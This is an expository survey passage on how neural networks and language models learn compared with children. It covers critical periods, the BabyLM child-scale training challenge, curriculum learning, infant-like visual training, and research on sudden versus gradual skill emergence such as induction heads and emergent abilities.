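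The researchers trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa language models on English and either German or Finnish, with 600 million tokens of each language. Some models were trained on both languages from the start. Others made six passes through the first language and then six through English. The models that started English later learned it at least as well as those trained on both from the start, which is the opposite of the human pattern. They also forgot almost all of their first language, and extending training to 48 passes per language did not prevent this.

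The models that started English late had one advantage, the ability to overwrite their first language. With continued training on the first language, GPT-2 learned English less well, but RoBERTa learned it better.

The researchers then reduced plasticity artificially when English training began, using a method called elastic weight consolidation. Apart from a constant factor, it minimizes

English loss + λ × Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

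where θᵢ* is the value of parameter i after first-language training, Fᵢ is its Fisher information, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty makes it costly to change parameters that matter for the first language. With it, the models kept much of their first language and learned English less well, as human adults do. This shows that a single loss of plasticity can produce both effects, but not that the brain works this way. The researchers chose λ so that the models did about equally well in both languages.

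Constantinescu and colleagues conclude that critical periods are not an inevitable result of successful learning. They admit that restarting the learning rate for the second language, as is standard practice, may have made their models unusually plastic.

Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (*Lost but not erased*, 2026) avoided this problem by keeping the learning rate constant after an initial warm-up. They trained speech recognition models on one language and then switched them to another, to imitate children adopted abroad. In models that switched from German to French, recognition of German fell to about the level of guessing without the audio. These models reached 93.6% accuracy in French, compared with 93.7% for models trained only on French.

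Yet when the researchers trained the models on German again, the models reached 70% accuracy in 14% fewer steps than models that had previously learned only French. Most of the advantage came from the lowest layers, which process sound before the model distinguishes speech sounds. Adopted people also relearn the sounds of a forgotten language unusually fast. The experiment shows that early experience can leave a lasting trace without a loss of plasticity. It does not explain why adults struggle with a second language, because these models learned theirs almost perfectly.

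### Loss of plasticity and larger models

Networks can also become worse at learning just because they have trained for a long time. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare and colleagues, 2024) is a leading study of this decline. It can affect a network that has seen only normal data, whereas a critical period depends on what the network saw early in training. Networks recovered from training on upside-down images, even after as many epochs as caused lasting damage with blurred images, so training time alone does not explain the damage from blur.

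The distinction is less clear in Pawlak's experiments. Starting with only 1,000 clear images did more lasting damage than blur, but resetting the learning rate removed that damage completely. Pawlak therefore treats a small early dataset as another kind of deficit.

Network size may also affect whether early training does lasting damage. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, trained image classifiers first on random labels and then mainly on correct ones. The damage lasted in small networks, but sufficiently large ones ended up almost as accurate as networks that had started with correct labels. The large networks relied less on the units that had been most active during the first phase.

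The same study trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and a billion parameters. Models that spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish ended with a higher loss on English than models that started with English. But the models that started with English saw 2.3 times as much English in total, so the result does not isolate the effect of order. The largest model saw only about 1.4 bytes of text per parameter, so it may have been limited by too little training rather than by its capacity.

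Early data can also have lasting benefits. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) used about 1% of the training data to teach a 135-million-parameter language model to track a list in which the last item added is the first removed. Doing this exercise before language training improved the model's answers to multi-step questions by up to 3.9 points on a 100-point scale, and an advantage remained after billions of tokens of text. The benefit was smaller when the exercise came partway through training and absent when it came at the end. Late exercises may also have damaged what the model had already learned, since it then did worse on one artificial reasoning task than a model that had never done the exercises.

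Such effects can appear only after further training. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), models with and without early exposure to music data performed about equally after later training on that data. After another round of training on something else, they differed substantially, and the models with early exposure often did better. These studies cover models of up to about a billion parameters, far smaller than the largest language models.

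### What networks can show about the brain

The constant-rate experiments show that early experience can have lasting effects without a biological clock. Plantinga and colleagues therefore argue that ordinary learning should be the default explanation, and that anyone who proposes a maturational window should show what it adds to that explanation. This is reasonable for the traces of a forgotten language, but less convincing for second-language learning in general, where Constantinescu and colleagues found that ordinary learning did not produce the human pattern.

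The timing of the critical period's end should depend on how much the animal has experienced if learning ends it, and on age if a biological clock does. In cats, rearing in darkness can lengthen the critical period, so age alone cannot set the timing. But experience may also trigger the biochemical changes, in which case both accounts would be partly right. Achille and colleagues suggest that the brain may prune connections because it has already lost the ability to reorganize them, rather than the reverse. Only animal experiments can settle which comes first.

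## Training on child-scale data, from 1993

Early experience can damage a network, but Elman claimed that a restricted start might also help one learn grammar. This claim led to the wider question of how much a network can learn from the amount and kind of input that a child gets.

### Starting small

*Learning and development in neural networks* (Elman, 1993) describes a recurrent network trained to predict each next word in sentences from a small artificial language. Some sentences contained relative clauses. In "boys who chase dogs see girls", for example, "see" agrees with "boys" rather than the nearer noun "dogs", so the network has to remember "boys" through the clause.

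The network failed when Elman trained it on the full mixture of sentences from the start. It succeeded when he began with only simple sentences and gradually replaced them with complex ones. It also succeeded on the full mixture when he erased its memory after every three or four words at first, then lengthened the interval in steps and finally stopped erasing it.

Elman's explanation was that a short memory hides long-range patterns, so the network learns only from short stretches of text. These are enough for it to learn to tell nouns from verbs and to learn simple agreement, which later learning builds on. If children learn the same way, their limited memory helps them learn language.

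Rohde and Plaut (1999), in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, ran similar simulations and found that networks learned such languages without simplified input or limited memory. Both restrictions hurt learning when the language became more like English, where meaning as well as grammar links words across a clause. For example, dogs are more likely to bark than boys are, which helps a network connect "dog" with "barked" in "the dog that the boy fed barked". Rohde and Plaut suspected that Elman's unrestricted networks had failed because their starting weights were too close to zero, which can make learning very slow.

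This refutes the claim that starting small is necessary. It does not settle whether a restricted start helps other networks on other data. Researchers could test that properly only once many of them were training on the same corpus.

### The gap between children and language models

Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, use an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. By age 12, that comes to

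12 × 2 million = 24 million words
12 × 7 million = 84 million words

The estimate includes speech that children merely overhear. The amount addressed to them can vary tenfold or more between cultures and social groups.

Developers of leading commercial models seldom publish how much text they use. Alibaba trained Qwen3, a model whose parameters it released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, that is 27 trillion words, or 320,000 to 1.1 million times as many as a 12-year-old has heard.

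### The BabyLM Challenge

The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, is a yearly competition to train the best language model on a child-sized amount of text. The Strict track allows 100 million words. The Strict-Small track allows 10 million, about what a child hears in the first two to five years.

The organizers supply a corpus, although later rounds let entrants assemble their own. In 2023, 56% of the organizers' corpus was transcribed or scripted speech, but film subtitles made up 31% of the total and speech to children only 5%. By 2025, recorded conversations with children made up about 29 million of its 100 million words.

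The main grammar test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Other tests cover word meaning, everyday knowledge and keeping track of objects as they move between boxes. Entrants give the model some extra training on each task in a group called GLUE before testing it on that task.

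One of the 2023 tests measured inductive bias. A model learns to sort sentences from examples that fit two rules. If "The big dog barked" is labelled 1 and "A dog barked" is labelled 0, the rule could be grammatical ("contains an adjective") or on the surface ("contains the word *the*"). The model's label for "A big dog barked" shows which rule it adopted. Scores run from −1 for always following the surface rule to 1 for always following the grammatical one.

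### Winning methods and scores

ELC-BERT won both text-only tracks in 2023. It gives each layer its own weighted mixture of the outputs of all earlier layers, whereas in most language models each layer builds mainly on the one before it. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, changed the training objective instead. It learned both to predict the next token and to fill in hidden tokens using the words on either side.

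Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, compare the grammar scores from both years:

| Model | Training text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| Best baseline, 2023 | 10 million words | 63% |
| ELC-BERT, 2023 | 10 million words | 80% |
| GPT-BERT, 2024 | 10 million words | 81% |
| Best baseline, 2023 | 100 million words | 75% |
| ELC-BERT, 2023 | 100 million words | 85% |
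| GPT-BERT, 2024 | 100 million words | 86% |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion tokens | 84% |

Individual people agree with the test's answers about 89% of the time, and their majority vote agrees 96% of the time. ELC-BERT, trained on 100 million words, also scored 0.47 on the test of inductive bias, compared with 0.26 for Llama 2.

However, these models processed far more words than a child hears. The 2023 winner passed through the 100-million-word corpus more than 450 times, for a total of about 45 billion words. A child hearing 7 million words a year would need over 6,000 years to hear that many. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, call so much repetition developmentally implausible. From that round on, the organizers limited entries to 10 passes, or a billion words in total for the larger track.

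The limit seems to have lowered scores. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reports that a GPT-BERT baseline trained under it on 10 million words scores about 72% on BLiMP, nine points below the 2024 winner. Some of the difference may be due to the winner's training text, two-thirds of which came from outside the BabyLM corpus.

In 2025 the organizers gave separate prizes for language tasks and for resemblance to people. The Strict prize for language tasks went to a diffusion model, which learns to restore text after varying amounts of it have been hidden. It averaged 58.4, below the 63.0 of the best GPT-BERT baseline. The Strict-Small winner was trained by hiding the tokens it was worst at predicting more often than the easy ones. It scored 58.3, slightly above the best baseline's 57.3.

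For 2026, the BabyLM Challenge organizers added a track in English, Dutch and Chinese. The rules now let entrants to the English tracks use images or feedback from a teacher model. On 8 September 2026, the top Strict-Small entry had an overall score of 42.25, against 37.38 for the official GPT-2 baseline in July. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* that an autonomous AI research system developed this entry. Among other changes, the system hid nearby clues to a missing word so that the model had to use information from earlier in the passage. This and a second change, meant to preserve what the model already knew, raised the score by only 0.23 points over the system's previous model.

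The overall score averages nine different measures, so it hides uneven abilities. The ten leading entries that Yang and colleagues compare scored 67% to 73% on BLiMP. They scored between 36 and 41 on a test of everyday physical knowledge, where guessing gives 37.5.

### Simple text first

Elman's idea returned as curriculum learning, in which a model is trained on examples in order of difficulty. It was the most popular approach in 2023, when 13 of the 31 teams tried it. They ranked text by sentence length, word frequency, grammatical complexity or how poorly a model predicted it, and some gradually enlarged the vocabulary. Most found no consistent improvement. One team tested many kinds of curriculum against careful baselines, and none brought widespread gains.

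Curricula were popular again in 2025, but the best results again came from new architectures and training objectives. In one 2026 entry, *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, a curriculum raised the score on a supplementary grammar test by 8.5 points but slightly lowered the score on BLiMP itself.

These results agree with Rohde and Plaut about simplified input. They are weaker evidence about Elman's other method, a memory that grows. The 2025 GPT-BERT baselines were trained on text in pieces of 128 tokens for the first 60% of training, then 256, then 512. This is close to what Elman did, but the baselines alone can't show whether the growth helps. Bazin and colleagues also point out that hiding the tokens a model predicts poorly is a kind of curriculum, set by the model's errors rather than by a researcher's idea of what is simple. Curricula based on a model's errors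 have affected learning more than those designed by researchers.

### Learning words from a head-mounted camera

Children hear words while looking at things, but text records only the words. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of video, with transcripts of what people said, from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered about 1% of the child's waking hours.

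The network turned each video frame and each utterance into a list of numbers. Training made the two lists more alike when the frame and utterance occurred together, and less alike when they came from different moments. If people often say "ball" when a ball is in view, the word and frames that show balls end up with similar lists.

In the test, the network received a single written word and had to choose the matching picture from four. It was right 61.6% of the time across 22 categories, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, scored 66.7%. When Vong and colleagues scrambled which utterances went with which frames, accuracy fell to about chance.

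This result shows that pairing words with sights can teach some word meanings without any built-in knowledge specific to words. But the test pictures came from the same child's recordings, and accuracy was only about 35% on photographs of objects from 64 categories against plain backgrounds. The network was also given transcripts, so it did not have to find words in a stream of sound, as infants must.

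One child's recordings might also be unusual, and 61 hours is very little. Long and colleagues (2024) released a larger collection, *The BabyView dataset*, with 493 hours of higher-quality video from children aged 6 months to 5 years. Networks trained on more of this data did better at both vision and grammar, but they still did worse than networks trained on curated datasets, especially in vision. Current methods learn far less from an hour of a child's experience than the child does.

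### Training with an infant's eyesight

A newborn's vision is blurred, with weak contrast and little colour. Long periods of early blur did lasting damage to the networks that Achille and colleagues trained, even though human vision normally starts out blurred.

Vogelsang and colleagues (2018), in *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity*, proposed that newborns' blurry vision is useful. Children born with cataracts who have surgery late start with sharper vision than newborns have, and many have lasting trouble recognizing faces. The researchers trained networks to recognize faces from blurred images first and clear ones afterwards. These networks learned filters that covered larger areas of the image, and they recognized faces at many levels of blur. Networks trained only on clear images did well mainly on clear images.

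The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Achille and colleagues tested their networks on clear images, where fine detail helps, while Vogelsang and colleagues used tests that favored networks able to do without it. The benefit may also depend on the task. Jang and Tong reported in the *Journal of Vision* in 2021 that the same sequence gave lasting resistance to blur in networks trained on faces but not in those trained on objects.

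Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision*, went beyond blur. They combined decades of measurements of how sharpness, contrast sensitivity and colour vision mature, and altered the training images to follow the same course. They then measured shape bias with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin:

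shape bias = answers that follow the shape ÷ answers that follow either shape or texture

A network that answers "cat" (the shape) 30 times and "elephant" (the texture) 70 times has a shape bias of 0.3. Ordinary image classifiers tend to follow texture, while people nearly always follow shape. Training on the developmental sequence produced the strongest shape bias reported until then. The networks were also more robust to distorted images and to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to fool a classifier.

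Training in developmental order has therefore helped vision models more than language models. This is likely because blurring images removes fine texture and so changes which of several adequate cues a network relies on. Putting short sentences first doesn't remove a similar shortcut. The vision studies also tested for robustness, while BabyLM mostly measures accuracy.

### Which words and rules come first

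A model can reach a child's level of skill without learning the way a child does, so BabyLM also compares the order in which models and children learn words. The comparison uses surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a word. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. The evaluators measure each word's surprisal at successive checkpoints and fit an S-shaped curve to estimate when the model acquired the word. They correlate these times with the ages at which children learn the same words.

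Models do poorly on this measure. In *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, an 18-layer model trained on up to 100 million words shows no reliable correlation with when children learn words. The official GPT-2 baseline has a correlation of about −0.12, so the words it learned earlier tended to be ones children learn later. Results vary with the architecture, and a 2025 entry that divides its work among specialized subnetworks did particularly well on word order.

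The method comes from Chang and Bergen's *Word acquisition in neural language models* (2022), which suggests why models and children learn words in different orders. Word frequency explained far more of the models' order than of the children's. Children learn words for concrete things early, even when those words are fairly rare, and take longer to learn common words such as "of". A model trained only on text has no contact with the things themselves, so concreteness gives it no comparable advantage.

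The agreement is better for grammar but still partial. In *Language acquisition: do children and language models follow similar learning stages?* (2023), Evanson, Lakretz and King trained 48 copies of GPT-2 and compared them with the speech of 54 children aged 18 months to 6 years. The models acquired grammatical skills in a consistent order, which partly matched the children's. The skills the models mastered last had been improving from the first steps of training, which is more like Siegler's overlapping waves than separate stages.

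The BabyLM models of 2025 also improved on BLiMP throughout training. However, their choices of past tense for invented verbs only started to become more like people's after the first 10 to 50 million words. Many children can add "-ed" to a new verb well before they have heard that much speech.

### What success and failure show about learnability

Text-only training leaves out tone of voice, gestures and the sight of what people are talking about. A passive learner also can't ask questions, choose where to look, or find out whether anyone understood it. These are plausible reasons why models need so much more language than children, but experiments that add what is missing have had little success so far.

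No entry beat the organizers' baselines for learning from text and images in 2024, and the only entry in 2025 also fell short. The cause may be how models combine text and images, or the ready-made image data that entrants had to use. Interaction produced slightly better results. In 2025, a baseline with the GPT-2 architecture that wrote continuations of texts and learned from a larger model's corrections averaged 37.3, compared with 36.2 for the same architecture trained on text alone. Neither result measures how conversation helps a child learn when the child wants something from the other speaker.

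The success of models trained on child-sized text bears on the poverty of the stimulus argument for innate grammar. Bazin and colleagues deny that BabyLM has refuted this argument, because high scores on BLiMP mostly concern common patterns and the argument rests on rare ones. On a benchmark built around those rare patterns, GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65%, where guessing would score 50%. It did little better than chance on forming questions, and training on 50 million words did not help. Children reach adult-like grammar by about age five, after hearing roughly 50 million words.

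The best evidence on the other side is Misra and Mahowald's *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024). They deleted every example of a rare English pattern, as in "a beautiful five days", from a BabyLM corpus and trained models on the rest. The models still learned the pattern better than altered versions of it, such as ones with a different word order, apparently by generalizing from more common phrases such as "a few days". Nativists doubted that a general learner could make this kind of inference, but this one success does not extend to question formation.

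Failures are harder to interpret, because a BabyLM model differs from a child in its architecture, its senses and its repeated passes over the same text. GPT-2 models scored the same on BLiMP whether they had trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children or of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues argue that a good model of a child should be sensitive to such a change, so children and language models must learn differently. But no one has tested how that change would affect children, and in some societies children learn to talk with little speech addressed to them. The models' failure to form questions after 50 million words is better evidence of a difference, because we know how children do on that task.

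## Whether language models learn in stages, from 2022

The average loss of a language model usually falls smoothly during training, but since 2022 researchers have reported some abilities appearing within a small part of a training run. As with children, such a change might be a new stage, rapid but continuous improvement, or a shift in the mix of strategies the model uses. Researchers can test these possibilities more directly in a model than in a child because they can look for the mechanism behind the new ability.

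### Induction heads

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied in-context learning in 34 transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text without any change in its parameters. They measured it as the average loss on the 50th token of a passage minus the average loss on the 500th.

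In models with at least two layers, the score rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed level. For the large models, this window was only 1–2% of training. The score is measured in nats, so 0.4 means that the model typically assigns the correct token about 1.5 times (e^0.4) as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

Pairs of attention heads that complete repeated sequences formed in the same window. Suppose a model reads the name "Dursley" as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and has just reached "urs" for the second time:

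1. A head in an earlier layer has copied information about each token into the position after it. The position of the first "ley" therefore carries a record that "urs" came before.
2. A head in a later layer, called the induction head, matches the current "urs" against these records and attends to the first "ley".
3. The induction head copies "ley" forward, which makes the model more likely to predict it next.

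This copying works even for random tokens, so it does not depend on a memorized list of common phrases. It also causes new errors. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, a model became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs". Some children similarly overextended a new rule by answering "equal" to every conservation problem.

One-layer models, which cannot form the pairs of attention heads needed for induction, never showed the sudden improvement in in-context learning. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single head could match on a blend of a token and the one before it, in-context learning developed in one-layer models and began earlier in deeper ones. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. The evidence for large models is mainly correlational,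 and the researchers had only 15 checkpoints.

The change may be fast because neither head helps much without the other, just as neither parameter of the two-parameter network changes much while the other is small. The plateau may therefore be a slow departure from a saddle. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that movement in only three dimensions of parameter space accounts for the formation of an induction head in a simplified transformer. The time this takes grows with the square of the context length.

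### A burst of grammar in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found another rapid change in BERT, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. They measured how well its attention heads linked words to their grammatical partners, such as "nests" to "builds" and "ugly". In three runs with different seeds, this measure rose sharply as the loss began a steep drop. It then levelled off while the loss kept falling and accuracy on the BLiMP grammar test began to climb, so the internal structure formed before the ability.

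To test whether the ability depended on the structure, the researchers trained other models with

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × attention between grammatical partners

A positive λ penalizes this kind of attention. When the penalty stayed in place throughout training, the structure did not form and the jump on BLiMP did not occur.

The penalized models still improved suddenly at around step 6,000, apparently through a different strategy that competes with the grammatical one. Penalizing grammatical attention for only the first 3,000 steps produced better models than ordinary training, though the advantage faded in longer runs. Models did worst when the penalty ended while the alternative strategy was developing rapidly. Keeping the penalty beyond that point did lasting harm to the grammatical structure, which Chen and colleagues interpret as the end of a critical period.

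They dated each change by finding the time t at which a curve f bends most sharply, that is, the t that maximizes

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

where Δ is a fixed interval. If a score is 50, 52 and 70 at three evenly spaced checkpoints, the value at the middle one is 18 − 2 = 16. But a perfectly smooth S-shaped curve also has a sharpest bend, so the formula can date a change without showing that it is discontinuous. In BERT, the steep drop in loss took at least 10,000 steps.

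### Jumps that come from the metric

A parallel dispute concerns models of different sizes. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers.

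Suppose an answer has 20 tokens and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p²⁰:

| Accuracy per token | Whole answers correct | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 4 |
| 90% | 12% | 2 |
| 95% | 36% | 1 |
| 99% | 82% | 0.2 |

Per-token accuracy rises by only 9 percentage points between the second row and the last, but the exact-match score rises by 70. Treating errors as independent is an approximation, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but it reproduces the shape of published results.

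Schaeffer and colleagues used arithmetic problems and four GPT-3 models to test whether apparent jumps in ability come from how answers are scored. Scores for whole answers jumped with model size, but the number of wrong tokens in the same answers fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that an earlier researcher had listed. Schaeffer and colleagues also created a jump on purpose by counting an image as reconstructed only if a network's error fell below a cut-off.

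McClelland's balance-scale network also changed its answers abruptly because it used cut-offs. Schaeffer and colleagues do not deny that some emergent abilities may be real. Their experiments compare finished models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to checkpoints from a single training run.

### Replies to the metric objection

The objection does not explain the two changes described above. Olsson and colleagues measured a difference between average losses, which has no cut-off, and Chen and colleagues found the same breaks with continuous metrics. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports simultaneous changes in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary.

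*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) ties abilities to a model's loss instead of its size. On two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, performance began to improve only once the training loss had fallen below a certain value. This threshold remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct answer or with the Brier score, a squared error that gives credit for near misses. However, performance started to rise at the threshold rather than jumping to a higher level.

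Some abilities need a minimum model size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only with enough layers, no matter how researchers score it. The number of layers stays fixed during ordinary training, so this requirement does not show that models learn in stages.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for jumps during training in the Pythia models, which have public checkpoints. They used five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. In one task, a model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between neighbouring checkpoints, at a time that depended on the seed.

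The researchers then ran the checkpoint from just before the jump with attention patterns copied from the checkpoint just after it. Copying the patterns of up to 16 heads recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier model could already do the rest of the task and lacked only the right attention patterns.

This is good evidence about what changed, but weaker evidence about how suddenly. The checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, or about 2.1 billion tokens for Pythia, which is nearly as long as the whole window in which induction heads formed. Plotting probability can also make a change look more sudden than it is. If p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)) and z rises steadily from −6 to 6, p rises from 5% to 95% in the middle half of that time.

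Measuring changes inside a network can reveal gradual learning behind a sudden improvement in performance. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly. Their small transformers learned addition that wraps around, as on a clock face, by converting it into rotation around a circle. The researchers tracked the parts of this algorithm and found that the network strengthened it gradually and later removed what it had memorized. The changes that caused the late jump in test performance had therefore been building up for some time.

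Some skills develop without even an apparent jump. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), representations of numbers develop smoothly as a language model trains. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) reports both patterns in a single run. Sentiment became readable from the model's internal activity within 1,000 steps, while information about syntax built up gradually. The study suggests that features tied to single words appear suddenly and those that combine several words appear gradually. Induction heads are a counterexample because they relate several tokens but still form quickly.

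### Smooth curves that hide jumps

The opposite mistake is to take a smooth average as evidence of gradual learning. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, or quanta, which it has either learned or not. It learns the most frequently used ones first, and the share of predictions that need the k-th skill is proportional to

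1 ÷ k^(α + 1)

for some positive number α. If every skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the predictions that need it, the loss still to be removed after n skills is roughly proportional to 1 ÷ n^α.

With α = 1, for example, 61% of predictions need the first skill and 15% need the second. Once the model has learned 10 skills, 5.8% of predictions still need one it lacks. The figure is 3.0% after 20 skills and 1.5% after 40. The model learns each skill abruptly, but later skills are needed so rarely that the total looks smooth.

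Michaud and colleagues built a task with 500 subtasks. In each, a network had to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd or even number of 1s. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped at a different time, while the average loss fell smoothly.

The results were less clear-cut on real text, where the researchers compared the losses of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens the loss fell at one particular model size, but for most it fell at several. They call the first kind of token monogenic, after traits that depend on one gene, and the second polygenic, after traits that depend on many.

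The idea of polygenic tokens makes the theory hard to refute, since enough small jumps can imitate any smooth curve. Michaud and colleagues concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise, since they had only one run of each size. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar distribution of subtasks from a different theory, in which networks learn them gradually and in parallel. So a smooth overall curve is not enough to tell whether the skills beneath it are all-or-nothing.

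Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, searched for jumps without deciding beforehand which skills to test. They divided the loss by example and also by direction of movement in parameter space. To a first approximation,

change in loss = sum over directions of (slope × distance moved)

If one direction contributes −0.20 to the change in loss and another contributes +0.05, the total of −0.15 does not show either contribution. The method corrects for curvature, then groups tokens whose loss along a given direction changed at similar times.

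The researchers tested the new method on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the skill of carrying a 1. In the group with the highest share of carries, 51% of tokens involved one, compared with 97% under the new method. Under the new method, 35.5% of the groups had their sharpest bend after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss had flattened, compared with none under the old one. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the groups matched grammatical patterns, such as "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause.

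The method searches many directions and reports the purest group, so it has more chances of finding a pure one. It also dates breakthroughs with the formula Chen and colleagues used, which finds a sharpest bend even in a smooth curve. The experiment is therefore better evidence that skills improve at different times than that each one arrives discontinuously.

### Several strategies in one network

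Averages can also hide a mixture of strategies, as Siegler found in children's addition. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) found such a mixture in two-layer transformers in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*. They trained the models on sequences from Markov chains, in which the current symbol determines the probability of each possible next symbol. Each chain had ten symbols, and the number of chains ranged from 4 to 2,048.

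A model could identify which training chains a sequence resembled, or it could estimate the probabilities from the sequence alone. Either way, it could use the frequencies of single symbols or of pairs, which makes four possible algorithms. At each checkpoint, the researchers fitted a weighted average of the four algorithms' predictions to the model's predictions, and the fits were almost perfect. For example, if two algorithms give a symbol probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, weights of 75% and 25% produce a prediction of 0.65.

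With 64 chains, the model moved from estimating with single symbols to estimating with pairs. After about 1,000 steps, it slowly shifted to identifying chains from pairs, which worked better on the training chains but worse on new ones. In another setting with 128 chains, the mixture weights changed markedly while the loss on the training chains fell smoothly. The researchers fitted these weights only to sequences from the training chains, but the weights also predicted when performance on new chains would suddenly change. This is stronger evidence for the mixture than a close fit alone.

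*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) examined how two strategies interact in a two-layer transformer. The model was given two handwritten characters with their labels, then had to label a third character of the same kind as one of them. Each of the 12,800 kinds of character had a fixed label throughout training. The model could therefore either copy the label beside the matching character or use the label it had learned for that kind to choose between the two it was given.

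Swapping the two labels shows which strategy dominates, because copying then gives the swapped label and recall gives the original. Copying dominated early in training. Both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, as the balance shifted toward recall, which eventually dominated.

The strategies shared parts. Heads in the second layer hardly changed during the shift, while heads in the first layer switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. On data that allowed only copying, a new network was stuck on a plateau for a long time, but it learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer of a network that had ended up using recall. One strategy can therefore help another form and later displace it, which Singh and colleagues call coopetition. Copying persisted when the matching character was an identical image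 instead of another drawing of the same character.

These results resemble Siegler's overlapping waves theory, except that a network can blend several strategies in one prediction, while a child typically uses one per problem. Siegler's simulation also does not allow one strategy to reuse another's mechanisms.

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) found that skills emerge in a fairly consistent order in models from 410 million to 13 billion parameters, even with different training data. Even a fixed order would not show that a model passes through stages, because the theory of Saxe and colleagues, which involves no discontinuity, predicts a fixed order just as Piaget's does.

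### How to tell the possibilities apart

Each training step changes the parameters only slightly, and the loss of a standard transformer varies continuously with its parameters, so a sudden improvement should look like a steep slope if a checkpoint is saved at every step. A discontinuity in the sense of catastrophe theory would instead be a jump in where training settles. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) reports that loss drops discontinuously in networks with standard softmax attention, and quickly but continuously in networks with a simplified form of attention.

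An experimenter could test for hysteresis by raising the share of repeated sequences in the training data in small steps and then lowering it. After each step, training would continue from the current weights until the loss settled. If induction heads appeared at a share of 30% and disappeared only at 10%, that would be good evidence of a discontinuity. If they appeared and disappeared at the same share, the change would probably be continuous, although noise in training can hide hysteresis.

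Singh and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles half of this test. They trained networks on data that allowed only recall, then switched to data that allowed both recall and copying. The networks went through a period of copying only if the switch came early. A network's history therefore affected how it learned, but the networks ended up relying on recall in either case, so the experiment does not show two stable end states.

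Rapid continuous growth should be detectable during the plateau in performance, as it is in the linear networks that Saxe and colleagues studied. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) measures an induction head's strength as its attention to the correct label minus its attention to the incorrect one. If closely spaced checkpoints showed this strength rising in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, the later jump in performance would need no separate explanation.

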